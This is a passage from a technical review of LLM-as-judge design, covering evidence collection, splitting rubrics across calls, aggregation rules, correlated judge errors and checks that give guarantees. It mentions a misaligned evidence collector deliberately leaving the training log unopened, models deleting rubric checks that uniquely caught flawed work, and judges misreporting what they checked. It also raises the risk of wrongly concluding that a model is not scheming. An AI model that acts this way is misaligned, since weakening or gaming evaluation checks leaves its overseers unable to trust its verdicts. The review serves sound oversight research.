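| Separate collector | The collector | Only if it looks in the folder or the training log and passes on what it finds |

The last design can bring back the risk of misalignment that an agentic judge posed. A misaligned collector could leave the training log unopened, just as a misaligned judge could, and unlike the checks, it can remember what it has done. You et al. describe a related risk, *upstream lock-in*, in which a mistake in locating evidence constrains every later judgement.

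Separating evidence gathering from judging still makes the choice of evidence easier to examine. The collector can record every item it sent to the check, every file it opened and every search that found nothing. Someone who doubts the verdict can then run the same check with different evidence. With an agentic judge, it is harder to tell whether a wrong verdict came from what the judge read or from how it interpreted what it read.

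The prompt for a check can also limit the collector's influence. With the example prompt from the previous section, a call that received only the report, the activity log and the plotting script should return "cannot assess" instead of passing the claim.

A more direct safeguard is to set a minimum set of evidence that the collector can't remove. A script could put the folder listing and the end of the training log into every packet about a reported result, and the collector could add anything else it found. The script's author would still have to anticipate which files matter. The minimum should also be short, because irrelevant material can make a judge worse. Zhuge and colleagues, for example, found that their code search module lowered agreement by four points.

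## Do separate narrow calls grade more accurately than one judge?

Once the evidence is in the prompt, a designer can put all 116 requirements from the invented replication into one call or divide them among many. The best available experiments suggest that dividing them improves accuracy when a judge has dozens of requirements to check against a long piece of work, but does little when the list is short or each item is easy. Splitting a single requirement into smaller questions lowers accuracy more often than it improves it. Nearly all of these experiments compare separate calls with a holistic judge, so they don't show how separate calls would compare with an agentic judge.

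### Four ways to spend the same budget

Akinwande and colleagues tested the division of requirements most directly. Every call in their experiments sees all the work, so they split only the questions. They define four arrangements for $K$ requirements, $S$ calls and a basic budget $B$:

| Arrangement | Calls | Verdicts per call | Budget per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | $K$ | $B$ |
| One call with the panel's whole budget | 1 | $K$ | $SB$ |
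| Repeated full judgements | $S$ | $K$ | $B$ |
| Divided requirements | $S$ | $K/S$ | $B$ |

A single call given the panel's whole budget can devote as much of it to each requirement as the panel can. If the panel still does better, it is probably because each of its calls returns fewer verdicts. Repeating the full judgement would show whether several opinions are enough to produce the gain without dividing the requirements among calls, but Akinwande and colleagues don't report separate grading results for this approach. In a related test, they repeated each call of a divided panel and took a majority vote, which raised kappa by only 0.011.

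Their main test uses an AI agent's attempt to replicate one paper, which PaperBench's experts had graded on 116 requirements. Claude Opus 4.8 graded either the full list or random samples from it, with the submission in every prompt, and the panel used one call per requirement. The figures are Cohen's kappa against the expert grades:

| Requirements to grade | One call per requirement | One call | One call, whole budget |
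|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.708 |
| 16 | 0.731 | 0.671 | 0.691 |
| 32 | 0.757 | 0.569 | 0.636 |
| 64 | 0.746 | 0.599 | 0.632 |
| 116 | 0.789 | 0.604 | 0.598 |

Across all five list lengths, the panel led the call with the whole budget by 0.142 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.107 to 0.178). The call with the whole budget got steadily worse as the list grew. The plain call was nearly as accurate with 116 requirements as with 8, but at 8 it was already well behind the panel. For this judge and submission, most of the plain call's loss in accuracy seems to occur as the number of requirements per call rises from one to eight.

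The budgets in this comparison are less equal than the definitions imply. Each panel call could produce up to 1,500 tokens, or 174,000 across all 116 calls, while the single call was limited to 8,000, or about 69 per requirement. The panel also read the submission 116 times. A higher token limit might help the single call, although Akinwande and colleagues found that raising the limit alone changed kappa by at most 0.04.

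Weaker judges also benefited from dividing the list. On the same submission, kappa rose from 0.35 with one whole-budget call to 0.42 with a panel for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.65 to 0.75 for Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.75 to 0.79 for Opus 4.6. A panel of Sonnet calls therefore matched a single whole-budget call to the stronger Opus 4.6. On a second submission, with 174 requirements, the Sonnet panel scored 0.165 and the whole-budget call 0.025, both too low to rely on.

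A more structured single call can close some of the gap. Akinwande and colleagues had the judge fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each requirement. With Opus 4.8 and 16 requirements, the table scored 0.671 and a panel with four requirements per call scored 0.690. With 116 requirements, the table fell to 0.570, below a plain single call, while the panel scored 0.743. The judge completed every table, so running out of space doesn't explain the drop.

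### Contracts and clinical trials

The second dataset, JudgmentBench, contains legal work that lawyers had graded. Akinwande and colleagues used 13 of its tasks and put the full contract, typically about 34,000 tokens, in every prompt. The panel graded four requirements per call:

| Judge | One call | One call, whole budget | Four requirements per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.338 | 0.381 | 0.436 |
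| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.559 | 0.591 | 0.622 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |

The panel came first with every judge, but its lead over the whole-budget call was small. The confidence interval for that lead excluded zero only with Opus 4.8, where it ran from 0.002 to 0.052.

The third dataset covers reports of clinical trials. Experts had answered 22 standard questions about how each trial's design or conduct might have biased its result. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.340 in one call, with or without the whole budget, and 0.416 with one question per call. The stronger judges didn't benefit. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.470 in one call and between 0.435 and 0.467 when the questions were split into smaller groups. In one comparison, a panel of Opus 4.8 calls scored 0.053 lower than the whole-budget call (interval 0.012 to 0.096).

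Splitting the work among several calls also didn't improve the grading of code patches. Akinwande and colleagues put up to 64 independent patches in one prompt and asked Opus 4.8 which were defective. A single call's AUC rose from 0.751 with 8 patches to 0.833 with 64, while four calls that split the 64 patches between them scored 0.757. When the judge could also run code, which makes it more like an agentic judge, splitting the patches again did no better than using a single call.

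Simple fact checks gave a similar result. Sonnet 4.6 compared 30 claims from a biography with a Wikipedia article. It scored 0.638 when it checked four claims per call and 0.634 when it checked all 30 in one call with the whole budget.

### Decision load

Akinwande and colleagues attribute these results to *decision load*, the number of verdicts a call has to return. In their model, a call that returns $n$ verdicts on a budget $b$ catches an unmet requirement $k$ with probability

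$$\rho_k \, g(b/n) \, h(n)$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the chance that the evidence can expose the failure, and $g$ rises with the budget per requirement. The load term $h$ stays near 1 while the list is within the judge's capacity and falls once the list exceeds it. Giving one call a larger budget raises $g$ but doesn't change $h$, which rises only if the list is shortened or the judge has more capacity. If stronger judges do have more capacity, that would explain why 22 clinical questions overloaded Haiku but not Sonnet or Opus.

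In a test of the model, Haiku 4.5 checked multiplications. Cutting the list from 32 items to 8, with the same budget per item, raised kappa by about 43 per cent on average. Increasing the budget per item from 16 to 128 tokens raised it by about 21 per cent. The two terms together accounted for 91 per cent of the variation.

A single call's capacity can depend on its budget and instructions, though. In another test with these multiplications, a single call scored 0.51 on a list of 64, but 1.00 when it had a larger budget and was told to work step by step. The same kind of instruction didn't solve the problem for the single call on the 116 PaperBench requirements, perhaps because checking a requirement against a submission is harder to write out than a multiplication.

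To find out what goes wrong under load, Akinwande and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4.6 which requirements it had checked. On two submissions, it reported checking 16 and 27 per cent of the requirements. It wrongly failed 74 and 88 per cent, respectively, of those that experts considered met, but passed none that they considered unmet. When a persuasive report accompanies the work, overload can produce false passes instead. But on the submission with 116 requirements, the judge reported checking every one and still wrongly failed 29 per cent of those that were met. Skipped requirements therefore can't fully explain the main result, unless the judge's account of what it checked was inaccurate.

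### How many requirements per call?

Sonnet 4.6 graded the 116-requirement submission more accurately with 32 requirements per call than with one, even though one per call gives the lowest possible load. Groups of 32 scored 0.860 and used 50,524 input tokens. One requirement per call scored 0.734 and used 1,155,404, about 23 times as many. A single call for all 116 requirements scored 0.697.

The size of that advantage is doubtful. In a separate test with the same judge and submission, single calls that each graded a random sample of 32 requirements, the same number as each call in the panel, scored 0.729. The panel's groups may have kept related requirements together, which could make them easier to grade, but random variation between runs may also explain much of the difference. Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.789 with one requirement per call and 0.743 with four, again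 in separate tests. The results support trying large groups first, but they don't establish 32 as the best size.

Large groups matter more for cost when the work is long. The submission in this test was only about 10,000 tokens, judging by the input per call, while the invented replication has 100,000. If every call reads all of it, the totals are:

| Design | Calls | Tokens read | Full-price equivalent with a discount |
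|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement per call | 116 | 11.6 million | 1.25 million |
| Four per call | 29 | 2.9 million | 0.38 million |
| Up to 32 per call | 4 | 0.4 million | 0.13 million |
| All in one call | 1 | 0.1 million | 0.1 million |
| Agentic judge, 40 steps | 40 | 1.0 million | 0.15 million |

The last column assumes that the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed at the start of another prompt. Such discounts are common, but their size varies. A designer can use them by putting the work first in each prompt and the requirements after it.

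The agentic judge in the table reads half the work, 50,000 tokens, in 40 equal portions, and its program sends the whole history again at every step. That comes to 1,250 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or about a million tokens. A panel of four calls would read less than half as much as the agentic judge while covering all the work. A panel with one requirement per call would read more than eleven times as much as the agentic judge.

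### RAND's case for a single rubric

In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend putting the whole rubric in one call. They tested two kinds of splitting, each on two benchmarks.

For the first kind, experts had already listed what an answer should contain. A separate call scored each item 0 or 1, and a program added up the scores. Dev and colleagues used this method for biology answers, with 1 to 22 items each. They also used it for AI agents' attempts to order DNA through a supplier's software interface. Experts had graded those attempts from 0 to 6.

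The second kind started from a descriptive rubric, such as one for school essays that describes what earns each score from 1 to 6. OpenAI's o4-mini turned the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, each with its own scale. An optimisation program then chose the subcriteria weights that minimised error on 85 synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues applied this to essays and to HarmBench, where a score from 0 to 3 measures how far a model complied with a harmful request.

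They measured the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so lower is better. Each cell gives the error with a single rubric, then the error after splitting:

| Judge | Biology, by item | DNA orders, by item | Essays, by subcriterion | HarmBench, by subcriterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 |
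| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 |

The model-written subcriteria did worse in all ten comparisons. On HarmBench, the error more than doubled for two of the five judges and rose by more than 70 per cent for the other three. The results for grading items in separate calls are much less clear. Separate calls helped the three weaker judges and hurt the two stronger ones on biology answers, and hurt all five on DNA orders, but the confidence intervals overlap in all of these item-by-item comparisons.

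The report's headline finding, that a single rubric cuts error by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the single rubric with the same kind of prompt given to weaker baseline judges, so it doesn't measure the effect of splitting. Dev and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because of their cost and less repeatable answers. They present strong evidence against model-written subcriteria for the judges they tested, but only weak evidence against giving each existing requirement its own call.

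### What one call can do with a list

A list of questions can help even if one call answers all of them. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, judges answered a checklist of about five items and gave an overall verdict in the same call. They received the checklist only if ten initial verdicts, given without it, disagreed enough. The paper tested eight judges with six ways of writing the checklist. When judges chose between two answers, using checklists selectively significantly improved accuracy in 20 of the 48 combinations. When they scored a single answer from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any combination.

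When choosing between two answers, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. So if a panel beats a judge that has no checklist, part of its advantage may come from the questions rather than the separate calls. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their single call the same requirements as the panel.

Separate calls may be no more accurate than a single prompt when the rubric is short. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared one prompt containing all nine rubric questions with a separate prompt for each. Both approaches had a rank correlation of 0.28 with human ratings, and the single prompt cost up to 4.8 times less.

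A trained model can even find the claims and check them in one pass. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model on the results of VeriScore, a fact-checking pipeline similar to SAFE. For a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 calls to verify the claims. The trained model reads the response together with about 4,000 tokens of search results, then lists every claim with a verdict.

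The new model's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual responses and at 0.94 when averaged for each AI model. Agreement on individual claims was lower. The new model gave the same verdict on 66 per cent of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on 18 per cent, and missed 15 per cent. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, an older pipeline that also makes mistakes. The reported speedup is 6.6-fold, but the average times given, about 104 seconds and 23 seconds, imply 4.5-fold.

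GPT-4o, given three worked examples but no special training, missed 71 per cent of the claims in one pass, and its scores correlated at only 0.33 with VeriScore's. Current models would probably do better. But the trained model learned from thousands of responses that the pipeline had split and checked. Its success shows that one pass can imitate many narrow checks, but it doesn't show that a designer could have done without them.

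### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that dividing a list of requirements differs from splitting each requirement into parts. Akinwande and colleagues tested both. In the splitting test, a model broke each requirement into two to four sub-checks, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined the answers without rereading the work. Compared with a plain panel, splitting raised kappa by 0.118 for Sonnet 4.6 on the main PaperBench submission but made no difference for Opus 4.8. On legal work, it lowered kappa by 0.097 for Sonnet and 0.152 for Opus, although dividing the list had helped both. These results fit the poor results that Dev and colleagues got with model-written subcriteria.

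List length also matters, at least for some judges. Sonnet 4.6's kappa in a single call fell from 0.772 with 16 PaperBench requirements to 0.553 with 116. Dev and colleagues' biology lists had at most 22 items, and Kola and colleagues' had nine, so they may have been too short to overload the judges. Neither study tested this by lengthening the list while keeping everything else the same.

Direct evidence on whether weaker judges gain more from separate calls is mixed. Separate calls helped only the weakest judge on clinical questions and only the three weaker judges on biology answers, and they helped the weakest judge most on legal work. But on the main PaperBench submission, the stronger Opus 4.8 gained 0.142 over the whole-budget call and Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.096, so a designer can't assume that a stronger model will make separate calls unnecessary.

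Neither Akinwande and colleagues nor Dev and colleagues split the evidence among calls, so splitting doesn't explain their disagreement. It may explain why step-by-step checks do better in some other studies. For example, Ling and colleagues' checks were more accurate when irrelevant premises were left out, and a call that reads all the work can't get that benefit.

How the scores are recombined probably matters too, though this is an inference from the rubrics. In one of Dev and colleagues' trees for essays, structure had 49 per cent of the weight, and argument, evidence and language shared the rest. An essay that scores 5 for structure and 3 for everything else gets a weighted average of about 4. But the original rubric gives a 3 to an essay with "one or more" of several weaknesses, such as inadequate evidence, and no weighted average can express that rule. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based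 LLM Relevance Judgments*, grade search results on four criteria in separate calls. They try combining the grades with a fixed sum and with a final call that takes both the grades and the passage as input. A final call of this kind can give a low grade for one serious weakness even if the other scores are high.

Finally, the studies measure different things, which could change which judge ranks higher. Akinwande and colleagues compare individual verdicts, while Dev and colleagues compare total scores, in which opposite mistakes cancel out. Suppose an expert finds 12 of 20 requirements met. One judge wrongly passes two and wrongly fails two, so its total is right but its kappa is 0.58. Another wrongly fails two and makes no other mistakes, so its kappa is 0.80 but its total is too low by 10 per cent of the scale. The first judge is the better choice only for someone who needs the total and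 doesn't need to know which requirements failed.

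## How should the separate verdicts be combined?

Suppose the calls on the invented replication return 112 passes and 4 fails, and all four fails concern the reported results. Different aggregation rules turn these verdicts into very different grades:

| Aggregation rule | Grade |
|---|---|
| All-must-pass | Fail |
| Up to five failures allowed | Pass |
| Average with equal weights | 97% |
| Weighted average, with a weight of 5 for each failed requirement and 1 for the rest | 85% |
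| Weighted tree, with half the grade for results and eight equal requirements under it | 75% |

A designer can also repeat each check and take a vote, which settles the individual verdicts before one of these rules combines them.

An equal-weight average of the verdicts gives a score of 97 per cent to a replication with an invented main result. Requiring every check to pass would reject that replication, but it would also reject correct work whenever a single check wrongly fails it.

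### How small errors add up

Suppose check $i$ wrongly fails correct work with probability $e_i$, and the checks' errors are independent. Under all-must-pass, the share of correct work that passes is

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

If work must pass every check and the checks err independently, ten checks that each wrongly fail 5 per cent of correct work will together pass $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, of it. With 116 checks that each wrongly fail only 1 per cent, about 31 per cent of correct work passes. For 90 per cent to pass, each of those 116 checks could wrongly fail correct work only about once in 1,100 times.

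Current judges are far from that. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 single requirements for research reports and coding agents' logs. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met requirements that a judge passes and the share of unmet ones that it fails. The best scores were 94.7 per cent on reports and 89.4 on coding logs, close to the human annotators' 94.5 and 90.5. If the best judge on coding logs were equally accurate on met and unmet requirements, it would pass all ten requirements for only about a third of correct work with ten requirements.

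In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model judges every criterion on a list correctly. They edited good answers so that each violated exactly one criterion, then had two models judge every criterion independently. One model got every verdict right for only 27 per cent of answers, and the other for 34 per cent.

Allowing a few failures rescues correct work, but it also lets faulty work through. The table assumes 116 checks with a false-fail rate of 1 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance of missing a real fault, as in the earlier worked example:

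| Failures allowed | Correct work that passes | Work with one real fault that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8% |
| 1 | 68% | 41% |
| 2 | 89% | 73% |

A better compromise is to require work to pass every check only for a short list of essential requirements, and to average the verdicts on the rest. With ten essential requirements and the same error rates, 90 per cent of correct work would pass all ten checks, compared with 23 per cent of work with one essential fault.

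Optional requirements are particularly poor candidates for the essential list. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges on research reports and found a kappa between them of 0.48 for nice-to-have criteria, compared with 0.57 and 0.53 for the two more important groups.

### What the checks demand

The false-fail rate depends heavily on what the checks require. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) graded security reports on 12 invented cloud-computing environments. They planted the flaws themselves, so they knew which reports were correct. When a report had to pass every check, six hand-written checks per environment passed about 96 per cent of correct reports, while twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 4 per cent. Both sets caught every flawed report. Switching between three Claude judges changed these pass rates by a few percentage points.

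Nearly all the generated checks that failed correct reports tested for something the task hadn't required, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Going from two hand-written checks to six, all limited to what the task required, raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52 to 100 per cent and didn't change the pass rate for correct reports.

The judge answered each report's whole checklist in one reply, so the study tests the content of the checks and the aggregation rule, but not the effect of making separate calls. Separate calls might have given similar verdicts on lists this short. When the same check appeared in a longer or shorter list, its answer changed 2.1 to 3.5 per cent of the time, about as often as when the judge answered the same list again.

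Across 12 versions of the rubrics, the product formula predicted the pass rate for correct reports to within 2 points. This is a weak test of whether errors are independent, because a check that fails every correct report makes the product zero either way.

Allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed a generated rubric from 5.6 to 69.4 per cent, with the judge's answers unchanged. Three rounds of rewording by a model had left it at 5.6 per cent. But the same allowance would badly weaken a good rubric. In the one environment that Asgari and colleagues describe in full, the hand-written checks caught five of six flawed reports, but four of those five failed only one check and would have passed with one failure allowed.

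They also used human-labelled answers and summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset for testing whether a text is faithful to its source. A judge with no checklist passed 81 per cent of the faithful texts. When ten generated checks were counted separately and a text had to pass all of them, 41 per cent passed. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75 per cent.

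One check prohibited conclusions that the source didn't directly support. It failed about half of the faithful answers to questions, because answering from several passages usually takes a small inference. In one case, the answer was that Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down. A judge giving one verdict can treat such an inference as harmless, but under all-must-pass a single "no" fails the answer. The paragraph format didn't help with the generated checks for security reports, probably because the content those checks required was missing altogether.

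Accuracy can hide this strictness, as it did for the simple judge in Zhuge and colleagues' study. The rubric that passed 5.6 per cent of correct reports would still be 89 per cent accurate if nine in ten reports in the test set were flawed.

### Finding the checks that matter

Asgari and colleagues also derived a way to find out which checks do useful work under all-must-pass. It uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. If $F$ is the set of checks that fail a piece of work, each check in $F$ gets a share of

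$$\frac{1}{|F|}$$

and every other check gets zero. To see why, imagine adding the checks to the rubric one at a time in random order. The work fails as soon as the first member of $F$ arrives, and each member is equally likely to be first. If the work is flawed, the share counts as credit. If it is correct, the share counts as blame.

Suppose three replications get these results:

| Work | Checks that fail it | Shares |
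|---|---|---|
| Flawed | "The log records the accuracy" and "The report matches the log" | ½ credit each |
| Flawed | "The log records the accuracy" | 1 credit |
| Correct | "The report gives confidence intervals" | 1 blame |

The first check has 1.5 credits and is the only one that catches the second replication, so the designer should keep it. Deleting the check on whether the report matches the log wouldn't change any verdict here. Deleting the one about confidence intervals would let the correct replication pass, and the remaining checks would still catch the same flawed ones. But a check with no credit may still be useful, because the labelled examples may not include the flaw it guards against.

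After Opus saw 36 labelled reports, it rewrote the rubric it had generated, and the pass rate for correct reports rose from 5.6 to over 80 per cent. The new rubric included a coverage check, which required the report to mention every other real weakness in the environment. This check flagged every report that left out a weakness from outside the original scenario.

The researchers then asked Opus to look for ambiguities and gaps in the rubric, this time without labels. Over four rounds, Opus deleted the coverage check in nearly every environment, once calling it "the vague completeness check". The share of those omissions caught fell from 100 per cent to 25 per cent in one run and 8 per cent in another. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised the rubric instead, it kept the check but turned it into a closed list of expected items, and the share caught again fell to 25 per cent.

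Across all revision runs on security reports, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only 2 had ever failed a correct report. The most reliable safeguard prohibited changes to checks that came from people or labelled examples, and blocked new checks that carried blame. It kept nine of ten runs within 5 points of their starting quality.

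### Averages, weights and trees

*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, weights each requirement in its average by importance, but not by how reliably a judge can check it. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that weighting verdicts equally means trusting a verdict on tone as much as one on length, which is much easier to judge.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence if the judge gives graded scores. Suppose one criterion's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when an answer meets it, while another's rises only from 0.4 to 0.6. The first affects the average four times as much. Converting the scores to yes or no and counting the yeses removes this difference but produces many ties.

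The choice of weights may not matter much when comparing two answers. Qian and colleagues combined the same verdicts in four ways, using a flat list or a tree, each with or without a further weighting scheme. Accuracy at picking the better answer ranged from 72.2 to 73.2 per cent with one judge and from 71.3 to 73.3 per cent with the other. This is compatible with the large effect that Asgari and colleagues found, because a stricter rule lowers the scores of both answers and often leaves the same winner, but it can push correct work below a fixed pass mark.

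A tree can cause more harm if it decides which checks to run. Qian and colleagues had the judge assess broad branches first and skip the requirements under any branch that seemed fine. Among answers with faults in several branches, this lowered the share for which one judge got every verdict right from 24 to 16 per cent, because wrongly passing a branch meant missing every fault under it. The share rose to 28 per cent when each requirement got its own check, with a prompt that stated where the requirement belonged in the tree.

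### Votes that share their mistakes

Voting on repeated checks corrects random errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge agreed with itself 86 per cent of the time when it repeated a judgement with the usual randomness. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority verdict of three runs was, on average, more accurate than a single run. The designer can also choose a stricter rule than a majority vote, as Ought did when it let the most sceptical judges decide each step of an argument.

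As the case of the missing training log showed, voting doesn't correct a mistake that most calls share. Suppose a check passes 15 per cent of flawed work. Taking the majority of three calls reduces that rate to 6 per cent if every flawed attempt has the same 15 per cent chance of passing on each call, but the rate stays at 15 per cent if the same attempts pass every time.

Most cases lie between these extremes. If any two of $n$ votes have errors with correlation $r$, and each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

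$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

For independent votes it would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Nine votes with correlation $r = 0.5$ count as 1.8 independent votes. As the number of votes $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at this correlation even a thousand votes count as fewer than two independent ones.

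Using several models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In a second set of results, from 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

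Newer studies measure the correlation between judges directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers:

| Judges | Correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
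| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine judges reached 72.0 per cent accuracy by majority vote, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent, and more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of that gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

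More effective votes don't always give better verdicts, because weak judges add errors as well as independence. The mixed group in the last row was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier judges alone.

The same pattern appears with rubric items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that a cheaper kind of judge had got wrong with high confidence. The models made the same errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), up to 100 verdicts from Opus 5.5 failed to recover the human preference in 8 of 23 comparisons between AI systems. With GPT-6 Luna as the judge, they failed in 16.

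In these studies, several judges answer the same question. In a panel of narrow checks, one model usually answers different questions about the same work, and correlated errors can then help or hurt. If false fails tend to cluster on the same few pieces of correct work, more correct work passes than the product formula predicts. But if several checks could each expose a fault, correlated errors make it more likely that they all miss it.

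### When repeated checks give a guarantee

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when passed checks limit the chance of accepting something false. In their model, a person tests an AI system's claim over several rounds, rejects it if any check fails, and accepts it after enough passes. Let $q_i$ be an upper limit on the chance that check $i$ passes a false claim. The chance that a false claim passes all $n$ checks is then at most

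$$q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

The checks don't have to be independent, but each limit must hold for every false claim, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds or how the AI system answers. It must also allow for mistakes by the person doing the checking.

Asking the same model the same question again usually doesn't meet this condition. If each call had at most a 25 per cent chance of passing any given flawed attempt, five calls would reduce the chance of a false pass to at most 0.1 per cent. But 25 per cent is normally an average across flawed attempts, and a comment that misleads the first call will probably mislead the next four.

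Using fresh randomness in each check can limit the chance that every check misses an error. Zhang and colleagues describe a person checking a large matrix product by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector of zeros and ones. If the product is wrong, each test has at least an even chance of exposing the error, so a person who made no mistakes would miss it in all five tests at most about 3 per cent of the time. With the human error rates they assume, the limit is 3.3 per cent, and a correct product passes at least 91 per cent of the time.

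Random checks are inefficient for finding a single fault in a long list. In another of their examples, a conference schedule has 100 requirements, and a person checks one at random in each round, with a 90 per cent chance of judging it correctly. The schedule would have to pass 332 checks to bring the chance of accepting a faulty one down to 5 per cent. Checking all 100 requirements once would take far less work.

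The same applies to the replication. Suppose its report contains 40 figures, and a script can trace any figure to the training log without error. If 10 of them are invented, 11 checks, each on a figure picked at random from all 40, have a better than 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one is invented, reaching that chance would take 119 such checks, so the script should trace all 40 figures instead.

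Each extra check also gives correct work another chance to be wrongly rejected. In one example with assumed error rates, Zhang and colleagues aimed for at most 10 per cent false acceptances and 20 per cent false rejections. Their limits guaranteed both targets for reviews of 2 to 11 checks, but not for a single check or for more than 11.

### When correct verdicts add up to too much confidence

The combined judgement can be wrong even if every verdict is right. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about using AI agents to research whether the next model is safe. Its example is ten papers that each give evidence that the model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Together the papers look convincing, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, none of them is good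 evidence.

For example, suppose each study always gives a reassuring result if the model is safe, and does so half the time if it is scheming. If the odds start even, ten independent reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that every study would then be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming after ten reassuring results is now about 9 per cent, roughly 90 times higher.

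In the replication, every check on the results may assume that the evaluation script used the test data and not the training data. If the script had loaded the wrong file, each check could still correctly confirm a number in the log, but all those numbers would be misleading. Adding up the passes would count one untested assumption many times. The designer could give that assumption its own check and, if that check fails, discard every pass that depends on it.

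This works only if the designer knows about the dependence. Bowkis and colleagues note that some shared assumptions will be unknown, and a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. Relying on a few key results would make the dependence simpler, but would require trusting whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for splitting up oversight don't solve the problem of recombining uncertain, correlated answers. They suggest borrowing from engineering safety cases, which can map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

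## What escapes every check when none sees the whole?

A panel can return 116 correct verdicts on a piece of work and still miss a serious fault. Sometimes no check covers the fault, which a designer can fix by adding a question. In other cases a check covers it, but its call doesn't include all the parts of the work needed to detect it. Fixing that takes a call or an aggregation rule that brings several parts together.

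### What the work leaves out

Suppose a paper reports results on three datasets, and the agent's report covers only the two where its replication came close to the paper's results. Checks that test only the claims in the report will miss the omission. Checks based on questions drawn from the paper can catch it if those questions cover every dataset in the paper's results table.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much this choice matters. A judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang compared four prompts. The first told the judge to split the candidate into claims and look for each in the reference, the second to split the reference and look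 for each claim in the candidate, the third to do both, and the fourth to apply a holistic rubric without splitting either text. Every design used a single call containing both texts in full, so the experiment tests the effect of what a judge is told to look for, not what a panel loses by using separate calls.

The clearest results come from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several readings. For each of 200 questions, the judge graded an exact copy of the reference and a version with only the first half of its answers. Each cell gives the accuracy on all 400 candidates, then the share of incomplete ones that the judge recognised as incomplete:

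| What the judge splits | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
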